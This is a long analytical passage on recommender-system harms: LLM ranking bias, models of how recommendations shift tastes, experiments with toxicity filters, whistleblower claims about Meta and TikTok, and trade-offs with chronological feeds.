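Value-based ranking relies on a language model to read the posts, and the model may be biased towards certain posts. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The six prompts included a simple "Rank these posts" and requests for engaging, informative or popular posts. They ran each combination of model, platform and prompt 100 times, producing 5,400 lists. The models received only the text of the posts, without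 likes or authors' names.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the posts that the models chose scored higher for polarisation than the pool they came from, by an average of 0.21 with the bare prompt and 0.15 even when the prompt asked for informative posts. Toxicity depended much more on the prompt. When the researchers asked for engaging posts, Claude's choices were more toxic than the pool by 0.14 and Gemini's by 0.12. When they asked for informative ones, both models' choices were less toxic than the pool by 0.10. GPT-4o Mini's choices differed less from the pool in toxicity with both prompts.

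The finding on polarisation may be mostly about subject matter. In each pool, the average polarisation score nearly equals the share of posts about news and social concerns:

| Platform | Average polarisation score | Posts about news and social concerns |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 45% |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 78% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82% |

The models also selected too many posts on that topic and too few about daily life, so they may favour news without favouring the more divisive of two posts about the same news. Comparing posts within a topic would help to settle this.

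The models also favoured left-leaning authors on X. These authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool, and their share of the chosen posts was nine percentage points higher. Right-leaning authors wrote 43% of the pool, and their share fell by about four points. The models weren't shown who wrote each post, so they must have responded to something in the text, and hiding the authors' politics would not help. Asking for popular posts nearly eliminated the excess of left-leaning authors, but most other prompts left it in place. The exact figures are uncertain because two other language models inferred the authors' politics and could not classify 37% of them.

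These biases matter because X began ranking its feeds with Grok in 2025. They are a weaker objection to the method used by Piccardi and colleagues, who asked the model whether a post expressed particular attitudes. Earlier work had compared such answers with human judgements, and a narrow question leaves less room for a model's biases than the instruction "Rank these posts" does. But a left-leaning model could still flag hostile posts from the right more readily than equally hostile ones from the left. The similar effects on Democrats and Republicans don't rule this out, because they are changes in how readers felt and don't show whose posts the extension moved.

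A company can test a model for political bias by writing pairs of posts that differ only in which party they attack and checking that the model flags both versions equally often. Pagan and colleagues recommend adding fairness constraints to the ranking itself, because changing the prompt did not reliably remove the bias. They tested models available in December 2025 and January 2026, so a company would have to test whichever model it uses and repeat the test after each update.

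## Planning for the way recommendations change preferences

A penalty for regret lowers the rank of videos that people wish they hadn't seen, but not of harmless videos that give someone a taste for something worse. For example, a woman who likes exercise videos might use a platform that removes every video promoting starvation. She watches calorie-counting tips slightly more often than strength training, so the ranker recommends the tips. Months later she cares mostly about losing weight, and she looks up starvation diets on another site. The platform's recommendations helped lead her to those diets, even though it never showed her a harmful video.

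In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) assume a perfect filter, so all the harm happens off the platform, and ask what the platform can still do about it.

### A model of changing tastes

The model represents the user and each item as lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, much as Instagram's retrieval networks do. An item's score for the user is exp(*u* · *v*). If the scores of the recommended items add up to *S*, she accepts one of them with probability

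*S* / (*S* + *c*)

The constant *c* is larger for people who are more inclined to look elsewhere. If a user rejects the recommendations, she picks from all items, including harmful ones. Her chance of picking an item is then its score divided by the sum of all scores.

Each choice shifts her tastes towards the item she chose:

new *u* = β × *u*₀ + α × *v* + (1 − α − β) × *u*

Here *u*₀ is her lasting disposition. A larger α means that items change her tastes more, and a larger β means that her disposition counteracts this change more strongly. The model averages the shift in her tastes over all the items she might choose. The platform's objective is the chance of a click minus λ times the chance of a harmful choice, both calculated for the tastes she ends up with.

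In a two-dimensional version of the opening example, the first number stands for exercise and the second for losing weight. The woman starts at (1, 0), and *c* is 1.

| Video | Numbers | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie-counting tips | (1, 1) | *e*^1 = 2.72 |
| Strength training | (0.9, −1) | *e*^0.9 = 2.46 |
| Starvation diet, on another site | (0, 2) | *e*^0 = 1 |

If the platform recommends the tips, she accepts with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73.1%. If it recommends strength training, she accepts with probability 71.1%. When she looks elsewhere, she picks the starvation diet with probability 1/6.18, or 16.2%. Her chance of a harmful choice is therefore 26.9% × 16.2% = 4.4% with the tips and 28.9% × 16.2% = 4.7% with strength training. So at the start, recommending the tips gives both a higher chance of acceptance and a lower chance of a harmful choice.

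Now let α and β both be 0.2. Choosing the tips once moves her to 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.2), while choosing strength training moves her to (0.98, −0.2). Because α and β are equal, her tastes eventually settle halfway between her disposition and the average video she chooses:

| Recommended video | Tastes settle at | Chance of a click | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
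| Calorie-counting tips | (0.97, 0.50) | 81.2% | 6.0% |
| Strength training | (0.95, −0.41) | 77.9% | 1.7% |

The tips still get more clicks, but they now lead to more than three times as much harm. Strength training is the better choice if λ is above about 0.8.

### Why a penalty for harm can have no effect

If the platform treats her tastes as fixed, it won't find this out, however much weight it puts on harm. The chance of harm is then the chance that she rejects the recommendation multiplied by the harmful share of what she picks elsewhere. The platform can change only the chance of rejection, so the recommendation she is most likely to click also has the least harm. Chee and colleagues prove that the usual list of highest-scoring items is then optimal for every value of λ, so raising the penalty on harm doesn't change the feed.

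An obvious fix is for the software to alternate between predicting where her tastes will settle and picking the best recommendation for those tastes. In the example, it starts with the tips and predicts that her tastes will settle at (0.97, 0.50). For those tastes, the tips score 4.3 and strength training scores 1.5, so it picks the tips again and stops, without λ affecting the result. If it had started from the tastes that strength training produces, it would have kept recommending strength training.

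Chee and colleagues prove that alternating can fall short of the best objective value by any amount, though the gap can grow without limit only if λ does, because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The more important problem is that the company believes it is penalising harm when the penalty has no effect.

### Following the effect on tastes

The algorithm that Chee and colleagues propose gives each possible recommendation a probability and adjusts the probabilities in small steps that raise the objective. For each step, it calculates the direct effect on clicks and harm, then adds the indirect effect from changes in users' tastes.

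No formula gives the settled tastes directly, but they satisfy an equation, *u* = *F*(π, *u*), where π stands for the recommendation probabilities. Differentiating both sides gives

change in *u* per change in π = (*I* − ∂*F*/∂*u*)⁻¹ × ∂*F*/∂π

where *I* is the identity matrix. With a single number instead of lists, this is easy to follow. If a change in the recommendations moves her tastes by 0.1 directly, and every shift in tastes leads to a further shift half as large, the total is 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Alternating ignores this effect when it chooses a recommendation.

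The calculation grows quickly with the length of the list. Choosing one film from 100 takes 100 probabilities per user, while choosing a set of three takes 161,700. Giving each film its own independent probability keeps the number at 100, but the list then has the right length only on average.

The theory also has a gap. Chee and colleagues' proof that tastes settle at a single point requires the item vectors to be short enough. The condition also limits the product of the item and user vector lengths, so shrinking the item vectors and lengthening the user's can't always satisfy it, as they argue it can, because the product stays the same. With the settings in their main experiments, no film could score more than about 0.1% above another at the start, so the proof can't cover users with real preferences, although tastes still settled in the simulations.

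### Tests on film ratings

Those simulations used 100 popular films and 100 users in each of five genres from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The platform recommended one film at a time and never recommended a harmful one, and λ was 100.

| Genre | Tastes treated as fixed | Alternating | New algorithm |
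|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% clicks, 7.1% harm | 77.4% clicks, 7.0% harm | 81.0% clicks, 5.5% harm |
| Adventure | 64.5% clicks, 4.8% harm | 66.6% clicks, 4.5% harm | 67.6% clicks, 4.1% harm |
| Comedy | 64.5% clicks, 6.2% harm | 68.4% clicks, 5.4% harm | 71.7% clicks, 4.5% harm |
| Fantasy | 60.3% clicks, 4.0% harm | 66.2% clicks, 3.4% harm | 64.9% clicks, 3.4% harm |
| Science fiction | 74.9% clicks, 5.4% harm | 74.2% clicks, 5.5% harm | 81.2% clicks, 3.7% harm |

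The new algorithm cut harmful choices by 15% to 31% compared with a method that treats tastes as fixed. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 77%, is for the combined objective in science fiction, compared with random recommendations. The improvement over the better of the other two methods in that genre is 37%. For fantasy films, the alternating method did as well as the new algorithm on harm and got more clicks.

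Chee and colleagues stress that the algorithm reduced harm without losing clicks. But they compared it with methods that don't plan for changing tastes. An algorithm that planned for those changes but maximized only clicks might have got more, as the calorie-counting tips do in the example.

The simulated users also followed the same equations that the algorithm used to plan, with the same α and β. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can solve the problem as posed, but not whether real people behave this way. The researchers acknowledge that old ratings can't show how someone would have reacted to films they were never offered.

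### Planning a whole sequence

Chee and colleagues count harm only after users' tastes have settled, which leaves out any harm before then. Reinforcement learning can count that earlier harm too. The software treats recommendations as a series of actions, adds up the rewards that follow, such as likes, and learns to favour actions that lead to high totals.

Singh, Halpern and colleagues took this approach in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*, which they presented in 2020 at FAccTRec, a workshop on recommender systems. As *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, their method maximises positive feedback while limiting a user's cumulative exposure to health risk. The limit applies to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases:

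maximise average total feedback, subject to CVaR of total risk ≤ limit

CVaR can lead to a different choice from an ordinary average. For example, one recommender might show 95 of 100 users one risky video a month and the other five users 40 each, for an average of 2.95 overall and 40 among the worst-off 5%. Another might show everybody four, making both averages 4. A limit of 3 on the overall average would allow only the first recommender, while a limit of 10 on the average for the worst-off 5% would allow only the second. The second shows more risky videos in total, but it is probably safer if harm comes from accumulation, as TikTok assumes in its clustering rules.

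Improving a system's worst outcomes tends to lower its average performance. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tested CVaR limits on an ad recommendation system, and the constrained versions earned less reward on average but did better in their worst cases. However, those worst cases were bad outcomes for the advertising system, not for anyone's health.

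Training is the harder problem. To learn that a sequence of recommendations is harmful, the software has to try it on real or simulated people, and simulating people requires a model of how their tastes change. Real people take three to six months to adapt, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), so a company that tested one version after another would get two to four results a year. That paper adds that developers had so far used reinforcement learning largely to increase long-term engagement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes such recommenders as still mostly experimental.

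### Do real people's tastes move this way?

Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, ask how to tell whether a food recommender fosters unhealthy eating or merely reflects what people already like. Viewing records alone are not enough to tell. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, distinguish changes in users' preferences from the retraining of models on responses to their own recommendations. The toy feedback loop described earlier requires only retraining, so a woman's feed can fill up with diet videos even if she likes them no more than before.

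The best evidence comes from the experiments on real feeds described earlier, and it is mixed. Two experiments on X shifted political opinions or feelings about the other party, but the changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020 had no measurable effect on several attitudes. Lasting dispositions also seem to matter, since people's earlier hostility towards women predicted who watched extremist channels. All these studies concern politics and prejudice, and they don't test whether harmless recommendations make people look for harmful material elsewhere.

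The case for planning is much weaker when recommendations have less effect on preferences. If videos changed the woman's tastes a tenth as strongly, her chance of a harmful choice would settle at 4.7% with the tips and 4.1% with strength training, instead of 6.0% and 1.7%. Chee and colleagues likewise found that their algorithm's advantage shrank as β rose.

Models can predict alarming shifts in opinion if they leave out people's tendency to return to their original views. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, each user has an opinion between 0 and 1. Users above 0.5 see content at 1, everyone else sees content at 0, and each item moves a user's opinion part of the way towards the content. If each item closes a tenth of the gap, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.98 and 0.02 after 30 items. If they were also pulled back towards their starting opinions as strongly as they were pulled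 towards the content, they would settle at 0.76 and 0.24.

De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a remedy that replaces some recommendations with random ones. If a fifth are random, the two users end up near 0.9 and 0.1 on average. The random recommendations reduced engagement in the simulation, which assumes for simplicity that people engage most with what they agree with.

People may also notice that they are changing and respond. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models users who consume less as their opinions drift from where they started, and works out when consuming less leaves them better off despite the content they miss. If many people behave like this, the calorie-counting tips would harm the woman and also lose the platform some of her attention.

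A company could collect the missing evidence on whether better recommendations reduce visits to harmful sites elsewhere. It could randomly vary which harmless videos it recommends to consenting adults and record their browsing on other sites for six months, as Chen, Nyhan and colleagues did with a browser extension. If 5% of people normally visited harmful sites and better recommendations cut that by a quarter, a test with about 4,200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

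### Is this steering people?

A platform that recommends strength training because of how it will affect the woman's tastes is trying to change her. Chee and colleagues cite Carroll and others, and Ashton and Franklin, who argue that recommendations that shift people's preferences may be manipulative. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) calls this concern "user tampering".

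One reply is that the ordinary ranker isn't neutral either, since it already moves her towards weight loss. This is a fair defence of predicting the change but a weaker defence of aiming for one, because a company that can move people's tastes on purpose can do so for its own benefit. With λ at zero, the same algorithm would recommend the calorie-counting tips, since they lead to tastes that produce more clicks. Chee and colleagues attribute the extra clicks in their tests partly to the algorithm choosing films that users become more likely to click as their tastes change.

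Other well-meant tools carry the same risk. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) proposes scheduling breaks for users to keep them engaged over the long term, and acknowledges that someone could use such schedules to foster addictive habits.

A company could reduce the incentive by using predicted changes in taste only to estimate harm, and calculating clicks from the user's current tastes. In the example, the platform would then choose strength training at any λ above about 0.5. Some incentive would remain, because in this model a user who accepts more recommendations has fewer chances to find harmful material, so making her easier to please still lowers the estimated harm.

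The definition of harm also matters more when the aim is to change tastes. If a filter wrongly treats war films as harmful, people who like them can see that some are missing. A planner with the same definition would steer those people towards liking war films less, and if it worked, they would no longer have a reason to complain. That is a good reason to ask people before trying to change their tastes. A woman recovering from anorexia might well choose a feed that leads her away from dieting, and she could also switch it off.

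## What protection costs in relevance, engagement and personalisation

A woman who chooses a feed that leads her away from dieting will miss some videos she would have enjoyed. The platform may lose some of her time and some advertising revenue. A dietitian loses a viewer if the software mistakes sensible advice for starvation tips. A company that measures only engagement will see its own loss but miss the woman's and the dietitian's. It can also mistake a benefit for a loss, because the woman may be glad to watch an hour less each day.

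### Choosing a point on the curve

Suppose a feed of 1,000 videos contains 50 harmful ones and 950 that the user wants. A classifier scores them all, and the platform removes every video above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of both kinds:

| Threshold | Harmful videos removed | Wanted videos removed | Wanted videos lost per extra harmful video removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | |
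| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 80 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 250 | 34 |

The trade-off curve, which plots wanted videos lost against harmful videos removed, gets steeper as the classifier removes more videos, because it removes the clearest cases first.

The last column shows how many wanted videos are lost for each additional harmful one removed. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 removes eight more harmful videos and 55 more wanted ones, so a company that does this treats one harmful video as at least as bad as the loss of about seven wanted ones. Data can't settle whether that is right. Losing seven wanted videos may be easier to justify when the harmful video gives instructions for suicide than when it promotes a get-rich-quick scheme.

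Engineers can use data to measure the trade-off between removing harmful videos and keeping wanted ones, and they can also improve it. A classifier that removed 43 harmful videos and 25 wanted ones would be better than both the 0.7 and the 0.5 settings, however one weighs harmful videos against wanted ones. Changing what the filter does with flagged videos can also help. In De Toni and colleagues' tests, nDCG fell less when the filter replaced videos than when it only removed them.

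The curve for engagement can look worse than the curve for wanted videos. If harmful videos hold people's attention, removing them reduces the time people spend on the platform, even when the classifier makes no mistakes.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to measure how hiding toxic content affects engagement. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements. For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Then, for six weeks, it hid posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants if a classifier scored the text above 0.3 for toxicity. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten people would call the text toxic, which the classifier's makers define as rude,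 disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion.

The extension usually hid a post in under half a second and moved the next one up. It cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts and comments hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | −0.4 minutes (could be chance) | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
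| Advertisements shown per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, weak evidence) | not measured |
| Visits to comment sections | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

The number of advertisements on Facebook fell more than the time spent there. Advertisements appear between posts, and Facebook served these people about 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the ones the extension hid.

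At the 2022 US price of $6.72 per thousand Facebook advertisements, showing each user 2.3 fewer a day would cost the company about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year. For 100 million similar users, the loss would be roughly $560 million a year. The real figure could be quite different, because the participants were heavy desktop users and the price of advertisements might change if there were fewer of them.

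The evidence for a loss is stronger for Facebook than for the other two sites. The preregistered engagement index fell by 0.032 standard deviations, and a broader index that the researchers built later fell by 0.054. After they allowed for similarity between each person's days, the fall in the broader index was significant at the 5% level for Facebook but only at the 10% level for the three sites together. For X, the re-ranking experiments by Stray and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues produced effects in opposite directions.

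People can be curious about toxic posts and still prefer not to see them, so spending less time on a platform doesn't necessarily mean enjoying it less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues varied how toxic a set of posts was. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. There was some evidence that they also wanted more money to read hateful posts again, but swearing made no significant difference to the amount they wanted.

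People whose feeds the extension filtered spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The estimated losses on the three filtered sites add up to about 2.3 minutes a day, so other sites may have gained about 80% of the time these three lost. A company that filters alone may therefore lose users' time to its rivals, and those users may see toxic posts there instead. If a law required every platform to filter, each would probably lose less time.

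The platform also doesn't get the full benefit of its filter. When people write less toxic posts, everyone who reads them benefits, including readers on other sites. The experiment probably understates this benefit, because the participants' friends still had unfiltered feeds. If a whole platform used the filter, its users might write fewer toxic posts, and the filter would have less to hide.

### Do the losses last?

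The fall in engagement was steady over the six weeks, so people didn't simply need a few days to get used to the new feed. But six weeks is too short to detect whether a cleaner feed keeps people from leaving, which is one important way it could offset the lost engagement.

Suppose a filter cuts each user's time by 9.2%, as on Facebook, but also reduces the share of users who quit each month from 2% to 1.5%. After six weeks, the company would see almost only the loss. It would take about 19 months for the total time users spend on the platform each month to exceed that of an unfiltered version. If the filter had no effect on quitting, the loss would be permanent.

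Platforms can run tests this long. TikTok did so with its dispersal safeguard but hasn't published the results. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for several months but couldn't follow people's phone use. Northwestern University reported that people enjoyed Bluesky's diversified feed more. That may predict whether they stay, but an eight-week study can't confirm it.

Some people at Facebook have suspected that the losses from not filtering come later. An internal study included a warning that the company could "keep feeding users fast-food, but that only works for so long". The published extracts include no measurements to support this opinion.

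### What the whistleblowers described

A company that is losing users to a rival may not want to wait 19 months. In March 2026, more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders told the BBC how social media companies had weighed safety against growth, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished. A former Meta engineer said his team had worked on reducing borderline content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, until management told it to allow more, which corresponds to raising the threshold in the table. He said management's reason was that "the stock price is down" and Meta was losing to TikTok.

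Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company launched Reels, its short-video rival to TikTok, in 2020 without enough safeguards. He shared internal research showing that comments on Reels had 75% more bullying and harassment than the main Instagram feed, 19% more hate speech, and 7% more violence and incitement. These figures are relative, so bullying could still be rare on Reels. Another former employee said Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while it refused safety teams two specialists in protecting children and ten in protecting elections.

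According to Motyl, safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch a protective feature, and those teams had reason to refuse because toxic posts get more engagement. The browser experiment supports his account of the incentive, at least for Facebook, but it can't confirm what any manager decided.

A member of TikTok's trust and safety team showed the BBC an internal dashboard that ranked a case in which someone had compared a politician to a chicken above a 16-year-old's report of sexualised images. He believed the company wanted to stay on good terms with politicians to avoid bans and regulation. A former TikTok engineer said he had started to see more borderline posts as the company changed its algorithm almost weekly to gain market share.

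Both companies rejected the claims. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its investment in safety and Teen Accounts. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said that dedicated teams handle child safety cases separately, so the ranking on one dashboard doesn't delay them.

Members of the UK Parliament raised the BBC report with Meta at a hearing on 24 March, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). One asked about an internal document which concluded that the financial incentives created by Meta's algorithms didn't seem to fit its mission. Rebecca Stimson, the company's UK policy director, replied that the documents were several years out of date and didn't reflect changes Meta had made in 2018 or changes to its advertising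 algorithm in 2025. If she meant the 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interactions", that change may have made hostile posts more prominent. The 2018 changes also came two years before Meta launched Reels, so her answer can't cover the research on Reels, though the question wasn't about Reels.

Stimson and TikTok's representative argued that harmful content is bad for business because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers react very strongly. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and many advertisers complained about safety, the average price of a thousand advertisements there fell from $1.75 to $0.68, but by 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Many other things affect that price, so it is only a rough guide to how advertisers react to harmful content.

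Published prevalence figures can't show how much the decision changed what people saw, because they leave out borderline posts.

### When people felt worse with less toxicity

A filter can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested a similar extension on 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, people with filtered feeds had 0.15 standard deviations more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control group.

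On standard questionnaires, anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression scores by 1.0 out of 27. These average changes are small, but the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. The difference was still there twelve weeks after the study began.

The filter also made people lonelier by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people learn what their friends are arguing about even from their friends' rude posts, and are left out when the filter hides those posts. Consistent with this explanation, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from large accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics instead of friends.

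To check whether any gaps in a feed might make people feel cut off, the researchers gave another group an extension that hid the same share of harmless posts at random. They found no effect on mental health.

The result is surprising, and other experiments don't clearly support it. The 2022 study found no significant change in well-being, but only about half of its participants answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues used a much larger sample and also found no significant change when they re-ranked feeds, including with the algorithm that moved toxic posts down. Moving a friend's angry post down may do less damage than hiding it, or the effect in the smaller study may be partly chance. Comparing hiding and downranking directly, with a few thousand people, would help to separate these explanations.

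The researchers suggest that platforms label toxic posts and let readers decide whether to open them, and that they filter friends' posts more lightly than influencers'. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They studied rude posts and comments, so the findings don't justify continuing to recommend videos that promote starvation or self-harm.

### One threshold for different people

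In the example of 1,000 videos, suppose one user would give up ten wanted videos to avoid a harmful one, and another would give up only one. The first user's threshold should be 0.5 and the second's 0.9. If the platform uses 0.7 for both, the first user sees eight more harmful videos than she would at 0.5, and the second loses 20 more wanted videos than at 0.9.

The trade-off between removing harmful videos and keeping helpful ones is hardest for people who rely on videos for support. Videos about recovering from an eating disorder use many of the same words and images as videos that promote one, so a classifier may confuse them. Suppose a woman in recovery would see 30 helpful videos and 20 harmful ones, and a filter removes 12 of the helpful ones and 18 of the harmful ones. Most people would hardly notice losing the 12 helpful videos, because they weren't watching them anyway. She loses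 two fifths of the videos that help her, but she is also the person the 18 harmful ones would have hurt most. Changing the filter's threshold can't solve this. She needs a classifier that can distinguish the two kinds of video, or a setting that lets her keep the channels she trusts.

Limiting the whole topic has the same weakness. In the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, accounts that searched for help and then watched mental health videos were shown more supportive videos than harmful ones. A cap that halved both kinds would therefore remove more supportive videos than harmful ones.

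Researchers studying how tastes differ need data on both people's preferences and the warnings on each item. Kovacs and colleagues released two such collections in 2025. One is the film collection described earlier, which has about 23 million ratings and counts a warning as present if at least 75% of the volunteers' votes support it. The other covers 306,111 stories from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, with 36 types of warning. It also records which readers, identified only by number, gave each story "kudos", the site's version of a like.

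A platform can't decide what to hide from average ratings alone. Films with blood or gore average 0.15 points lower than others on a scale that ends at 5, but individual users are divided over them. On the fan fiction site, 73% of a random sample of 1,000 readers had given kudos to more stories labelled as pornography than to stories without the label, so filtering out labelled stories by default would hide much of what they read. The 73% probably overstates their preference, because 57% of the stories in the collection carry the label and even readers who chose at random would tend to pick more stories with it than without.

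Both collections are also limited because people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Somebody who can't bear to see an animal die may never rate a film that shows it. The people who most need a warning are then missing from the data on it, and a company that set its defaults from ratings would underestimate how many of them there are.

Letting people choose avoids some of these problems. X's representative told the UK committee that the company was testing topic filters in the US that let users turn off politics. An MP replied that this made users responsible for the problem. His objection is fair for misinformation, which people may not recognise, but a person who avoids films about miscarriage knows her own reasons better than any classifier could infer them. She would still have to trust the platform with that information.

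### Turning personalisation off

The most drastic remedy is to stop personalising the feed. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That version doesn't have to be chronological or the default. A platform could comply by listing the most popular videos in a country, which would still reward engagement.

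A chronological feed removes both personalised predictions and engagement ranking. In experiments during the 2020 US election, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the apps. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

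The mixed result makes sense because Facebook's ranking demoted poor sources as well as rewarding engagement, and sorting the feed by time removes both effects. Sorting by time also favours whoever posts most often. Facebook's emergency changes after the election may have exaggerated the difference, if they made its usual feed cleaner than normal for part of the experiment.

On X, a chronological feed changed the mix in other ways. In the 2023 experiment that Zhuravskaya helped to run, some participants used an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, report what the feeds contained:

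| Type of post | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| From political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| From entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Political, from any account | 50.2% | 46.5% |

Turning the algorithm off slightly reduced political content on X but increased it on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues didn't count toxic or violent posts, and a post by an activist isn't necessarily harmful. The survey by Milli and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence, since it found less anger in Twitter's chronological feed.

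X also lost less engagement than Meta seems to have lost. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered an index of engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Switching people the other way raised it by 0.14. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

About 24% of the participants were already using the chronological feed before the experiment, although the algorithmic feed was the default. A sizeable minority can therefore be expected to choose an option like the one in Article 38, at least on a site where people go for news. Fewer would probably choose it on TikTok, where many people follow few accounts and come for videos by strangers.

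A list of popular items may expose people to more sensitive content than a personalised one does. Kovacs and colleagues compared recommendations with what each user already liked. For films, the list with the highest average ratings had the most warnings relative to those favourites. The personalised model had the fewest, and its picks carried warnings less often than the films the user already liked. For fan fiction, random picks had the most warnings and the personalised model again had the fewest. This is plausible, because a personalised model can leave out gore for someone who avoids it. But the film model was very inaccurate. Only about one in 500 of its top-ten picks was a film the user was known to have rated highly, so researchers should repeat the comparison with a better model before anyone relies on it.

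Either design has benefits and drawbacks for the woman with anorexia. A list of popular videos would contain few about dieting, because most people don't watch them, but it would also contain few about recovery. A chronological feed would show her posts from the accounts she follows, including any diet accounts the old algorithm led her to follow.

### Creators who lose their audience

When a filter wrongly blocks a video, the viewer usually loses less than the creator. At the 0.5 threshold in the earlier example, a viewer loses 80 of 950 wanted videos, but the platform replaces them and she may never notice. If the classifier keeps misjudging the same few creators, though, they could lose most of their viewers.

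Stimson told the committee that downranking a post can cut engagement with it by 80% to 90%. She was defending Meta's decision to label and downrank a fake video of an MP joining another party rather than remove it. Many people would think that reduction too small for the fake video, but it would be close to removal for an accurate video that a fact-checker or classifier had misjudged.

TikTok takes any video it refers to fact-checkers out of the For You feed while they assess it, and keeps it out if they can't reach a conclusion. This prevents a false claim from spreading in its first hours. But an accurate report of breaking news can also fail to reach the people it was meant for, even if the fact-checkers clear it the next day.

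A toxicity filter is more likely to misjudge some creators than others. The makers of the classifier used in the 2022 toxicity experiment warn that swearing can raise its scores too much. In the survey, people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a similar, milder one. A comedian who swears could therefore lose viewers who would have enjoyed the joke, even as the filter's average toxicity score improves.

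An MP told the committee about a diner in her constituency as an example of what a mistaken removal can do. The diner had more than 32,000 followers on Facebook, and customers used its page instead of its website. Meta took the page down and told the owner only that she had violated community standards. She couldn't properly contest the decision because Meta hadn't told her which post was the problem. She also couldn't reach anyone at the company, so the MP contacted people she knew there, who warned that it might take a while. Stimson accepted that Meta's systems "are not completely perfect" and offered to look into the case. The committee didn't establish whether the page had broken a rule.
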